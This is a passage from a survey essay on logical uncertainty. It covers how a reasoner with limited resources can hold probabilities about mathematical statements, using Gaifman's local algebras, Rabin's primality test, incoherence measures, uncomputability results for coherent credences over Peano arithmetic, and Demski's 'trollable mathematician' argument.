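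Hacking answered the charge of laziness by weighing the effort of further thought against its expected benefit. Skipper and Bjerring think we still need an account of what ordinary people can and cannot infer with their limited resources. Like Hacking, they are reluctant to say that a person's beliefs must already include the consequences of their other beliefs. They instead describe reasoning as a process, so that logical competence consists in what a person can come to infer. Pettigrew regards the two projects as complementary, since one describes how a person reaches a logical discovery and the other how their credences should change afterwards.

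Pettigrew's version requires too much in one respect. Suppose someone who understands "if" learns p on Monday and "if p then q" on Tuesday. Monday's lesson rules out the worlds where p is false, and Tuesday's rules out those where p is true and q is false. No world where q is false remains, so the person must be certain of q, even if they have never thought of the two lessons together. The same happens with a chain of a thousand conditionals, so this version brings back the omniscience that Hacking's examiner was meant to keep out. Pettigrew says a statement cannot become true in all of a person's open worlds without the person realising it, but in this example q can. He could reply that Tuesday's lesson does not rule out the remaining worlds where q is false until the person draws the inference, but then the worlds only record inferences the person has already made.

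### Information in separate places

One way to stop separate lessons from combining automatically is to give a person more than one set of open worlds. Most English speakers cannot think of a word ending in "mt" when asked for one, but when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word, they say yes at once. They have the information, but only the second question brings it out. David Lewis proposed in 1982 that beliefs can be fragmented in this way, with different fragments guiding different actions.

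Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned this into a theory of credence and choice in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). They represent a person by a family of credence functions, one for each situation in which the person might have to choose. A condition of local coherence ensures that obvious logical information becomes available as the person's attention moves from one question to the next. A train of thought is a series of such moves, and the person can choose the next one by its expected usefulness. This partly answers the charge of laxity, because a rational person must take the obvious steps and often has good reason to take more, but is never required to have taken them all. To apply the theory, someone must still specify what counts as obvious.

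Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that either impossible worlds or fragments describe what goes wrong when people reason badly. His first example is a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake by pointing out a bishop move that leaves only two replies, both of which lose. None of this would be news to the player, who knew how every piece moves. Schwarz asks what impossible situation the player could have had in mind when the move seemed safe, since the player did not imagine that the bishop was unable to move or that its move was no threat. The player had all the information but had not put it into a form that could guide the choice.

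Fragments come closer, but Schwarz thinks they simplify too much. The player can easily combine two or three facts about the position but fails with seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. People store information in many formats, and the player may fail because converting between them is too hard, or because the information is stored in something like a badly indexed database. Schwarz admits that there may be no simple theory that covers all these cases.

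This objection is convincing against impossible worlds as a description of the chess player's mind, but weaker against using them to keep track of probabilities. A spectator who has a minute to bet on whether the move was safe needs one probability for "safe" and another for "not safe". Two weighted lists of sentences can represent those probabilities, even though nobody can imagine in detail the situation that one of the lists describes.

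Like Good's axioms, the revised axioms do not determine the size of the weights. Someone who knows that a digit of π has exactly one of ten values must give those values credences that add up to 1, but the axioms do not settle how to divide the total.

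## Probability within a limited set of sentences

Hacking's axioms let credences depend on whatever a person happens to have worked out. In Haim Gaifman's stricter account, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the reasoner works with a finite set of sentences chosen for the problem and counts only proofs in which every line belongs to that set. The probability axioms apply within the set, but the reasoner may be uncertain of a theorem if every proof of it uses a sentence outside the set.

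In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the primes. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is composite, without finding its factors, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole announced that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to refute Mersenne, so a coherent person would have given his claim a credence of 0 in 1644.

Say that a sentence is locally provable if it follows from the axioms by a proof made wholly of sentences in the set. Say that A locally implies B if adding A to the axioms makes B provable in the same restricted way. For sentences in the set, the conditions on credences can be written as follows:

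- (I) P(A) ≥ 0.
- (II) If A is locally provable, P(A) = 1.
- (III) If not-(A and B) is locally provable, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), provided that "A or B" is in the set.
- (IV) If A locally implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B).

In ordinary probability theory, condition (IV) follows from the other three. But that derivation uses the sentence "A or not-B", which a small set may not contain, so here the condition must be assumed separately.

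Now take a toy set of five sentences about Mersenne's number:

- L: the lines of a certain long multiplication are correct.
- If L then M.
- M: 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 2^67 − 1.
- If M then C.
- C: 2^67 − 1 is composite.

If L and the two conditionals are axioms, modus ponens leads from L to M and from M to C, so condition (II) forces the credence in C to be 1. If we delete M from the set, no local proof of C remains, so C may have any credence from 0 to 1, including the low one that Mersenne presumably had. If we then added the lines of Lucas's calculation, which proves C without M, the credence in C would again have to be 1.

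Putting M back can move the credence in C from 0.1 to 1 in one step. The usual rule for learning, which removes some possibilities and scales up the rest, doesn't describe this change because the reasoner previously had no credence in M.

### Why Gaifman limits the sentences and not the length of proofs

Letting the reasoner use any sentence, but no proof longer than, say, 100 lines, would not remove the need to respect longer proofs. Implication within 100 lines isn't transitive. A may imply B in 80 lines and B may imply C in 80, while the shortest proof of C from A takes 160. The limit is meant to let the reasoner be surer of A than of C in such a case. But the two short proofs require P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C), which together give P(A) ≤ P(C). A chain of short proofs can be any length, so the credences would have to respect proofs of any length.

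Sentence A locally implies sentence B if B can be proved from A using only sentences in a limited set. Local implication is transitive, because joining a proof from A to B with a proof from B to C adds no new sentences. It therefore orders the sentences, and grouping together those that locally imply each other gives what Gaifman calls a local algebra. This resembles the Boolean algebra of propositions in standard probability theory, except that "and", "or" and "not" are only partly defined. For example, two sentences in the set have a conjunction only if the set contains one.

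Gaifman criticizes Hacking for setting no rule for which of the available inferences a person has made. Without such a rule, the sentences that someone knows may have no logical structure for a probability function to respect. Gaifman's reasoner can't fail to infer q from p and "if p then q" when all three sentences are in the set, so ignorance comes only from sentences that the set leaves out.

One idealisation remains, which is that the reasoner must find every local proof. A computer can do this fairly easily by going through the set repeatedly and marking each sentence that follows in one step from those already proved. Every pass except the last marks at least one new sentence, so a set of 1,000 sentences needs at most about 1,000 passes. If each rule uses at most two premises, this takes roughly a billion checks. Repeating the search with each sentence in turn as an extra premise gives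 the whole ordering. The four conditions are then linear equations and inequalities in 1,000 unknowns, which computers can solve efficiently, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete. People are less thorough and may miss q even with all three sentences in mind.

### A randomised test for primes

Gaifman's main illustration is a test that mathematicians use to find large primes. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, gave a precise bound on its errors, building on Gary Miller's earlier method. To test an odd number n, one writes n − 1 as 2^l × m, with m odd. One then picks a random number b between 1 and n, raises it to the power m, and squares the result l times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n.

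If n is prime and b is smaller than n, the last remainder must be 1, by Fermat's little theorem. When n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. So either the list starts with 1, or n − 1 appears just before the first 1. Any other pattern proves that n is composite, and Rabin calls a b that produces one a witness.

For example, take n = 561 and b = 2. Since 560 = 2^4 × 35, the list starts with the remainder of 2^35, which is 263. Squaring gives 166, then 67, then 1. The number before the first 1 is 67, not 560, so 561 is composite. (It is 3 × 11 × 17.)

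Rabin proved that for any composite n greater than 4, at least three quarters of the possible values of b are witnesses. The probability that a composite number passes one round is therefore at most 1/4, and the probability that it passes k rounds with independently chosen values of b is at most 4^-k. A prime always passes. Rabin and Vaughan Pratt used the test to search downwards from 2^400, and within minutes they had identified 2^400 − 593 as the largest prime below 2^400.

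To turn this into a credence, we need a prior probability that n is prime. Near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers with 400 binary digits, this is about 1 in 277, or 1 in 139 among odd numbers. Gaifman assumes only that the prior probability is at least 1/1000, which is cautious for a randomly chosen number with up to about 430 decimal digits.

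With a prior of 1/1000, the odds against n being prime start at 999 to 1. A prime always passes ten rounds, and a composite passes them with probability at most 4^-10, or 2^-20, so ten passes reduce the odds to at most 999 × 2^-20. This is below 2^-10 because 999 is less than 2^10, so the probability that n is prime is above 1 − 2^-10. After fifty passes, the odds are at most 999 × 2^-100 and the probability is above 1 − 2^-90.

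Gaifman's reasoner can learn from this primality test because its limited set of sentences includes "n is prime" and sentences about the results of the rounds, but not the sentences that a proof or refutation would need. An omniscient reasoner would learn nothing from the test because it would already know whether n is prime.

### Why 4^-10 is not the probability of error

A composite number passes ten rounds with probability at most 4^-10. How likely a passing number is to be composite also depends on how common primes are among the candidates. Suppose we test 4^10 (1,048,576) composite numbers, and each passes each round with the maximum probability of 1/4. On average, one of them will pass all ten rounds. If one candidate in a thousand is prime, the batch also contains about 1,050 primes, all of which pass. About one in 1,050 of the passing numbers is therefore composite, even though each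 composite had only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

The table gives the probability that a number is composite given that it has passed, for several priors. The figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if composites pass as often as Rabin's theorem allows.

| Prior probability that n is prime | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | About 1 in a million | 8 × 10^-31 |
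| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,050 | 8 × 10^-28 |
| 1 in a million | 49 per cent | 8 × 10^-25 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9 per cent | 8 × 10^-22 |

Mathematicians often overlooked the prior probability that a number is prime. In *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988) quote Donald Knuth's remark that if one certified a billion primes with 25 rounds of testing each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one millionth. They agree with the figure but call the obvious argument for it fallacious, because there could be far more mistakes if every composite number passed a round with probability exactly 1/4.

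Knuth's figure holds, at least for large enough numbers, because most composites almost always fail. Only about 2 per cent of the choices of b let 42,799 (127 × 337) pass, and none let 15,015 pass. Composites that pass nearly a quarter of the time, such as 79,003 (199 × 397), are rare. A number that passes the first round is more likely to be one of these, so the rounds are not independent for a randomly drawn number. A composite's chance of passing each new round is still at most 1/4, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

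In *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993) studied a procedure that draws random odd numbers of a fixed length until one passes t rounds of the test, and bounded the probability that this number is composite. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* extended one of their results to show that this probability is at most 4^-t for every length. The popular figure of 4^-t is therefore right for numbers drawn this way, but proving it required studying how composites behave on average. For the strong Lucas test, another randomised test, only worst-case bounds existed until *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) gave average-case ones.

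Rabin warned that it is "nonsensical" to say that a particular number that has passed 50 rounds of testing is prime with probability 1 − 2^-100, since it is either prime or not. Beauchemin and colleagues say that if you don't know where the number came from, and so have no prior, you are "at a complete loss". The most they would add is that if a number that has passed k rounds is composite, you have seen an event whose probability was at most 4^-k.

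Gaifman's comparison with stones answers Rabin's objection. Suppose at least one stone in a thousand is of a certain kind, and a chemical test always passes those stones but passes any other stone with probability at most 1/4. After a stone has passed ten independent tests, nobody would hesitate to call it probably one of that kind, although it either is or isn't. The calculation is the same for the number. Unlike the question about the stone, the question about the number could be settled by thinking for long enough, but that doesn't help a person who hasn't done so. The worry about priors is more serious, since an opponent might send only awkward composites. Even so, a person who started with a prior of one in a billion that the number was prime would have almost no doubt left after it passed fifty rounds.

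In August 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena announced AKS, a polynomial-time test that can in principle prove any prime to be prime without relying on chance or an unproved assumption. They published it as *PRIMES is in P* (2004). ACM SIGACT's *2006 Gödel Prize* (2006) citation notes that all earlier polynomial-time tests were either probabilistic or relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved. *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* explains that under this hypothesis, enough repetitions of Miller's test amount to a proof. In practice AKS is much slower than Rabin's test, so people who need large primes for cryptography still use randomised tests. Anyone who has not run AKS on a given number still has to base their credence that it is prime on something else.

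### Measuring how incoherent someone is

Another approach keeps the standard axioms and measures how badly a person breaks them. Rounding a set of probabilities can make them incoherent, but rounding to two decimal places is usually a much larger mistake than rounding to ten. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) divides the loss that an opponent can guarantee by the size of the bets needed to guarantee it. The rate of incoherence is the largest such ratio over all combinations of bets.

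Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A. They will pay 6 dollars for a bet on each that returns 10 dollars if it wins, so they spend 12 dollars and get back 10 whether or not A is true. The loss of 2 dollars is 0.1 of the total stakes, and no other combination of bets gives a higher rate. If we divide by the largest single stake instead, the rate is 0.2. This approach to measuring incoherence allows either version. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* later compared several measures and argued for one Dutch book measure and a matching measure of distance from coherence.

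The choice of what to divide the loss by matters a great deal in mathematics. Suppose φ is a theorem and someone has credence 0.999 in it. An opponent can buy a bet on φ from them at 0.999 of the stake and is certain to win. If we divide the person's loss by the most they could lose on that bet, the rate of incoherence is 1, because the certain loss is also the largest possible one. A credence of 0.001 gives the same rate. Dividing by the stake instead gives rates of 0.001 and 0.999, which is far more sensible. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) use this version for logic and mathematics in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*.

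They also show that an incoherent person can reason without making things worse. Suppose someone's credences in three exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. For a bet on the third possibility that is called off if the second is true, the usual formula gives a price of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or 2/3 of the stake. Paying this price doesn't increase the rate at which an opponent can make this person lose.

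Learning can gradually remove incoherence. A square drawn inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, fills 2/π of the circle's area, or about 0.6366. Someone who doesn't know the sixth decimal digit of π can pick random points in the circle and count how many land in the square. Under mild conditions, updating by Bayes's rule brings their credences closer to the true value of 2/π, and their rate of incoherence falls towards 0. This can take a very large number of points. In one example, 10^16 points are enough to make the person more than 99.9 per cent sure that the digit is a 2.

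Seidenfeld and colleagues object that Gaifman's closure conditions are still too strict, because real people's reasoning need not fit any such rules, and that Gaifman supplies no theory of how to make decisions with these credences. The first complaint is fair to the extent that people overlook local proofs. But for a single mathematical statement, their own measure, the rate of incoherence, is just the distance between the credence and the truth value, so a lucky guess about a digit of π scores better than a careful credence of 1/10. Nobody can work out their own rate without first finding the digit. The measure describes progress well, but people can't use it to decide what to believe at the start.

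### Fair bets on a whole class of questions

MacFie avoids rewarding lucky guesses by scoring methods rather than single answers. A method is a function that gives every question in a class a number from 0 to 1, the fair price of a bet on "yes". MacFie doesn't assume that these numbers obey the probability axioms. One chooses a distribution over the questions, sets a limit on computing resources, and looks for the method that has the best average score within that limit, such as the lowest average squared error.

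Suppose a method must estimate the probability that a random odd number of 400 binary digits is prime. Always answering 1/2 gives an average squared error of 0.25. Always answering 1/139, the proportion of these numbers that are prime, lowers it to about 0.007. If the method runs ten rounds of Rabin's test, answers 0 when a number fails and uses Bayes's rule when it passes, the average squared error is below one in a million. Under MacFie's ranking, a method can therefore do better by using the proportion of primes and by spending more time on each number, within whatever limit applies.

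We have to judge methods by their average performance over a class of questions. If we judged them by their worst case, always answering 1/2 would be best for any class that the method couldn't settle exactly, and the theory would be useless. But the average depends on the class and on how often each question comes up. Suppose the questions ask whether particular digits of π are 7s. If a tenth of the digits in the class are 7s, a method that does no calculation scores best by answering 1/10. The same digit in a different class may get a different answer, and nothing in the model determines which class is right.

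MacFie applies this to Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proof. Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true with probability above 0.99999. Mathematicians would want such a probability to be objective, and MacFie doubts that it would be. Uncertainty would also accumulate, since a result that relied on 1,000 independent claims, each with probability 0.99999, would have a probability of only about 0.99. A chain of proved theorems can be any length without this loss of certainty.

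A trader with limited computing power may also be able to exploit the prices. Suppose a seller uses a polynomial-time method to price bets on whether formulas are satisfiable. Unless P = NP, some polynomial-time buyer can make more than a fixed profit at infinitely many formula lengths, according to a theorem by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that MacFie draws on. So there may be no efficient pricing method that is safe from every efficient opponent.

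MacFie restricts the model to questions that some program can always settle, because a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation would never pay out. Gödel's example of a statement that might have neither is that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not 0. He thought its probability approaches 1 as one checks more values of n. The logician George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, and for which n it would exceed 0.999.

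## Why coherent credences about arithmetic cannot be computed

Boolos's question, asked about arithmetic as a whole, is whether any program, however slow, can calculate a coherent credence in every sentence of arithmetic. No program can, even with unlimited computing time, so this obstacle is separate from the time that deduction takes.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defines coherence relative to PA by replacing necessary truth in the usual probability axioms with provability in PA. A coherent P therefore gives every theorem of PA probability 1, and P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

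If PA is consistent, as is assumed from here on, some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in PA, and a coherent P can give such a sentence a probability of 0.3, for example. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories that include PA. A complete theory contains either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ, and P(φ) is the total weight of the theories that contain φ. One can think of P as the opinions of someone who has had unlimited time to prove everything provable and still has to guess about the rest.

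### Turning credences into a theory

Suppose that some program computes a coherent P. It need not print exact values, which may have infinitely many digits, but it can estimate any P(φ) to within any margin of error. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that this is impossible by using such a program to build a theory:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, for example with shorter ones first.
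2. Let C be the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far, with P(C) > 0, and let φ be the next sentence on the list. "C and φ" and "C and not-φ" exclude each other and together amount to C, so their probabilities add up to P(C). At least one of them is therefore positive.
3. Estimate both probabilities with smaller and smaller margins of error until one estimate is larger than its margin. That probability must be positive. Accept φ or not-φ accordingly, and go on to the next sentence.

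Step 3 always finishes because a positive number eventually exceeds a margin that shrinks toward 0. The procedure never has to establish that a probability is exactly 0, which would be impossible with finitely many estimates.

The accepted sentences form a complete theory. It is consistent with PA, because if PA refuted some conjunction C of accepted sentences, then P(C) would be 0 and the procedure would not have accepted them all. It contains every theorem of PA for the same reason. It is also computable, because we can check whether it contains φ by running the procedure until it reaches φ.

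But by the Gödel–Rosser theorem, PA has no computable, complete and consistent extension. Suppose that a program D answers "yes" for the sentences in such an extension and "no" for all others. Gödel's coding gives a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "D answers 'no' when given R". If D answers "no", PA can prove this by tracing the computation. R is then a theorem, so it belongs to the extension and D should have answered "yes". If D answers "yes", PA can prove that too, which refutes R, so D should have answered "no". So neither D nor a program that computes P can exist.

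A sentence like R also gives a stronger result without an argument about theories. Suppose a program estimates P(R) to within 0.1, and let R be equivalent to "the program's estimate of P(R) is below 0.5". If the estimate is below 0.5, PA proves R, but R's credence is at most 0.6. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, PA refutes R, but R's credence is at least 0.4. This argument does not use the addition rule, so it shows that any computable assignment of credences, coherent or not, is off by at least 0.4 on some sentence that a finite calculation would settle.

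Mercier and colleagues show that no program can even produce, for each probability, lower bounds that rise towards the true value. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not-φ), a lower bound for not-φ gives an upper bound for φ. The two bounds would close in on P(φ) from both sides, so the program would compute P, which is impossible.

### Learning "for all n" from its instances

Coherence has a gap that matters for anyone who wants to learn from examples. Gödel's statement about π has the form "for all n, ψ(n)", where a finite calculation settles ψ(n) for any particular n. A coherent reasoner must be certain of every true instance but may still doubt the generalisation. In 1964 Gaifman introduced a condition that closes the gap:

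P(for all n, ψ(n)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

Let p be a person's initial credence in a generalisation, and let q be the limit, as n grows, of their initial credence that all the instances up to n are true. After they have confirmed the instances up to n, their credence in the generalisation is p divided by their initial credence that all those instances are true, and this quotient approaches p/q. Under Gaifman's condition q equals p, so the credence approaches 1 as long as p was not 0. Without the condition, a person with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 would never become more than 40 per cent confident, however many instances they checked.

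The extra 0.3 belongs to theories that contain every instance of the generalisation and also its negation. Such theories can be consistent. PA can prove of each particular number that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that no number does. Adding to PA the statement that some number does encode such a proof therefore produces no contradiction. In a structure where all these sentences are true, the number that encodes the proof is an extra one, larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

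Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior (a set of credences held before any evidence) that learns generalisations in this way. They also wanted it to give positive probability to every sentence that could be true, since no evidence can raise a credence of 0. They found that these requirements conflict. For example, PA proves every instance of the claim that PA is consistent, so each instance has probability 1. Gaifman's condition then gives the claim itself probability 1 and its negation 0, although the negation is compatible with PA. Hutter and colleagues therefore kept Gaifman's condition, weakened the other requirement and proved that some priors satisfy both. But by the argument above, no program can compute such a prior for a theory that includes PA.

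In arithmetic, besides helping with learning, Gaifman's condition lets the reasoner know whether Gödel's statement about π is true, even if PA can neither prove nor refute it. If the statement is true, each instance has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the statement does too. If it is false, PA proves a counterexample, so its probability is 0.

The same happens with statements that combine "for all" and "there is", such as "for every n, there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2". For a given n, if such a pair exists, PA can prove it, so the claim that one exists has probability 1. If none exists, every claim that a particular pair qualifies is false and has probability 0. By Gaifman's condition, the claim that some pair qualifies then has probability 0 too. So every instance of the original statement has probability 1 if true and 0 if false, and by the same condition so does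 the whole statement. Mercier and colleagues repeat this step for sentences with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there is", and conclude that P gives 1 to every truth about the ordinary numbers and 0 to every falsehood.

No formula of arithmetic can define such a P, which is a stronger limitation than having no program. This follows from Alfred Tarski's proof that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. If a formula True(x) did, there would be a sentence L equivalent to "L does not satisfy True", and L would be true exactly when it was not true. Formulas of arithmetic can describe what any program prints, what its output converges to, and even limits of such limits, so none of these can equal a coherent P that satisfies Gaifman's condition.

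Gaifman and Snir (1982) accepted this consequence in the best-known theory of this kind, presented in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. They added symbols for empirical facts to the language of arithmetic, so that a sentence could say, for example, that the 13th toss of a coin lands heads. They treated arithmetic as the same in all possible worlds and gave its truths probability 1, which left uncertainty only about the empirical facts. They called a prior more dogmatic if it gave probability 0 to more of the consistent sentences, and proved that making a prior less dogmatic requires making it harder to define. They measured that difficulty using only the prior's values on simple combinations of empirical facts.

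Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, because a prior that counts as easy to define still gives arithmetical sentences probabilities that nobody can define. They also show that dropping Gaifman's condition from the axioms would not help on its own, because the condition follows from the other axioms if every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers, as Gaifman and Snir assume. One also has to replace "true in all these worlds" with "provable", as in the definition of coherence relative to PA. The objection is decisive for logical uncertainty, since a theory that starts with all the truths of arithmetic cannot describe someone who is still looking for them.

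### Estimates that settle down eventually

Without Gaifman's condition, a coherent P can at least be the limit of a computation. Mercier and colleagues start from PA and go through all sentences, adding each one unless the theory built so far refutes it. No program can carry this out, because no program can always determine that a sentence has no refutation. But a program can approximate it in rounds, where round s uses only proofs of up to s symbols and builds the theory as if there were no others. Whether a given sentence is included changes only a finite number of times.

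This gives every sentence a credence of 0 or 1, so conditioning can't change any of them. Mixing several such theories fixes that. For example, one could put weight 0.7 on a theory that starts from PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and 0.3 on one that starts from PA plus the denial. The mixture is coherent and can change when evidence arrives, and a program's estimates still converge to it.

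Mercier and colleagues think this is of little use to finite beings. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve. Here no program can calculate how fast the estimates improve. If one could, anyone could run the estimates long enough to guarantee a given margin of error, and P would be computable.

It would still be good to keep at least part of Gaifman's condition, by having the estimates converge to 1 for every true Π1 sentence. Logicians call a sentence Π1 if it says that all numbers pass some finite check, as Gödel's statement about π does, and Π2 if it says that for every n some m passes a check, as the statement about pairs of primes does. In an abstract released in 2014, Will Sawin and Abram Demski report a result from a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: any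 reasoner whose estimates converge this way, and which has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

The reason again involves a self-referring sentence. Let S be equivalent to "the program's estimates of S fall below 0.01 infinitely often", where 0.01 could be any small positive number. This is a Π2 sentence, because it says that for every round n there is a later round m with a low estimate. Suppose S is false. Then all the estimates from some round N onwards are at least 0.01, and so is their limit. But "all estimates of S from round N onwards are at least 0.01" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability converges to 1. It implies not-S, so the probability of S converges to 0, which contradicts the limit of at least 0.01. S is therefore true, so its estimates fall below 0.01 infinitely often and their limit is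 at most 0.01.

The result means that a reasoner whose credences come from a program cannot be right about every Π1 sentence, even in the limit, without being confidently wrong about some Π2 sentences. It can still be reasonable to generalise from examples in mathematics.

### Sampling random theories

Mercier and colleagues' mixture contains only hand-picked theories. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski described a less arbitrary prior. A random process generates an endless series of sentences, one symbol at a time, with short sentences more likely than long ones. Each sentence is kept unless it contradicts those already kept. P(φ) is the probability that φ is eventually kept. Demski stated this for first-order logic in general, and starting from the axioms of PA gives a prior for arithmetic.

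This prior is coherent. A theorem never contradicts the sentences kept so far, so with probability 1 it is eventually kept. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. At most one of them can be kept, and once "φ or ψ" is kept, not-φ and not-ψ cannot both be kept, so either φ or ψ eventually is.

For a toy example, suppose that the process can only generate four sentences, with these probabilities:

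| Sentence | Chance on each draw |
| --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 |
| not-A | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 |
| not-B | 0.1 |

If A and B are unrelated, A is accepted whenever it is drawn before not-A, which has probability 5/7. If A and B are incompatible, drawing A first means it is accepted, and drawing not-A or B first excludes it. Drawing not-B first leaves A undecided, and A then has a 5/7 chance of being accepted. The total probability that A is accepted is 0.5 + 0.1 × 5/7, or 4/7.

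Someone who has not noticed the incompatibility will therefore calculate 5/7 when the right answer is 4/7. Demski's method for approximating the prior can err in the same way. To estimate P(A), a program draws random sentences until it gets A or not-A. After each draw, it spends a limited time looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It repeats this process many times, searching a little longer in each repetition, and records the proportion of repetitions that end with A. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer and the proportion converges to P(A). The program can never determine how far its current estimate is from P(A), because the next contradiction it finds may change the estimate.

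Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out the more practical weakness that convergence in the limit does not constrain the credences in any particular round. An approximation could assign absurd credences to a statement about a program's output until it had run the program, then switch to 1 or 0, and still converge to a coherent P. Requiring certainty in round n about every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols leaves the same gap as I. J. Good's weakened axiom.

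One proposed remedy, inductive coherence, concerns patterns across many sentences. Suppose a fast program prints three sentences for each n, and PA proves that exactly one of each three is true. The reasoner's credences in the nth set of three, as held in round n, must then have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows. If two of the three are always plain contradictions, the remaining sentence is a theorem, and the reasoner's credence in it must approach 1. This holds even if the shortest proofs of these theorems grow too fast for the reasoner to find them by round n.

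They meet the requirement by changing what Demski's process samples. The modified process draws random programs and treats everything a program prints as a batch of claims, which it accepts if the whole batch is consistent with what it has already accepted. If a short program prints an infinite list of theorems, the process can accept the whole list at once. But a single round may take exponential time or longer.

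### Misleading someone with true theorems

So far the reasoner has proved every theorem itself. A person learning mathematics usually gets theorems one at a time from a teacher, a journal or a search program. Demski's essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that conditioning on each theorem as it arrives, which is the obvious way to learn from it, can go badly wrong.

Suppose a program can compute a mathematician's credences. These credences can't be coherent with PA, but they can obey the laws of propositional logic, which a program can check, though slowly. Suppose also that the mathematician gives positive probability to every sentence that propositional logic and the theorems learned so far do not rule out. Demski calls the person who chooses the next theorem for the mathematician to learn a troll. The troll never lies, and wants to lower the mathematician's credence in some unsettled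 sentence x. The simplest version of the troll's method, mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, has three steps.

1. *Find a theorem t that the mathematician thinks is no more than 50 per cent likely if x is true.* There must be one. Suppose that the mathematician's program gives exact fractions, and let R be equivalent to "the credence in R, given x, is at most 1/2". If the credence is at most 1/2, running the program proves R, and the troll uses R as t. If it is more than 1/2, running the program refutes R, and the troll uses not-R.
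2. *Prove "x implies t".* This is easy, because anything implies a theorem. The troll shows the mathematician the implication but keeps t itself back.
3. *Let the mathematician condition on the implication.* This rules out the case where x is true and t is false, which contained at least half the probability of x. It doesn't touch the cases where x is false. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.

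Suppose x starts at 1/2 and t has probability exactly 1/2 if x is true.

| Case | Before | After learning "x implies t" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x and t | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x and not-t | 1/4 | 0 |
| not-x | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The credence in x drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The new credences also come from a program, so the troll can find another t and repeat the process. Ten such theorems take the odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 1,024, a credence below one in a thousand. To push the credence back up, the troll does the same to not-x. If each theorem changes the odds by exactly a factor of 2, twenty of them will bring the mathematician from near-certainty that x is false to near-certainty that it is true. If PA never settles x, the troll can keep moving the credence up and down forever.

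Mathematicians sometimes respond to implications in this way. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But a troll can find endlessly many unexpected consequences of any unsettled sentence, and none of them is evidence against it, because they are all theorems.

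The method works just as well on a sentence that someone will later prove, so the mathematician can be almost certain of the wrong answer shortly before the proof appears. This is a problem even if opinions about sentences PA cannot settle don't matter much. Demski worries less about hostile teachers than about people who happen to look at proofs in an order that misleads them.

Two proposed defences against the troll did not work. Demski had hoped that a reasoner would do better by conditioning on t being provable instead of on t itself, but a similar argument defeats this for a wide range of sentences. Someone at MIRI suggested that the mathematician should take account of how the troll selects theorems, just as one would discount a handful of blue balls from someone who was picking out blue ones. That is sensible in ordinary life, but Demski had no good model of it, and the follow-up *You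 can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy. A troll who lacks the computing power to find theorems that halve the odds can use theorems with a smaller effect.

### A prior with a floor and a ceiling

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, which Sam Eisenstat then found, that is safe from this kind of manipulation. It resembles Demski's earlier one. A random process generates an endless sequence of sentences, with a fixed chance μ(S) of producing each sentence S, and discards every sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat this sequence as the order in which the mathematician learns theorems. If the fifth theorem the mathematician learns is "x implies t", they condition on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is 'x implies t'", and not just on the implication.

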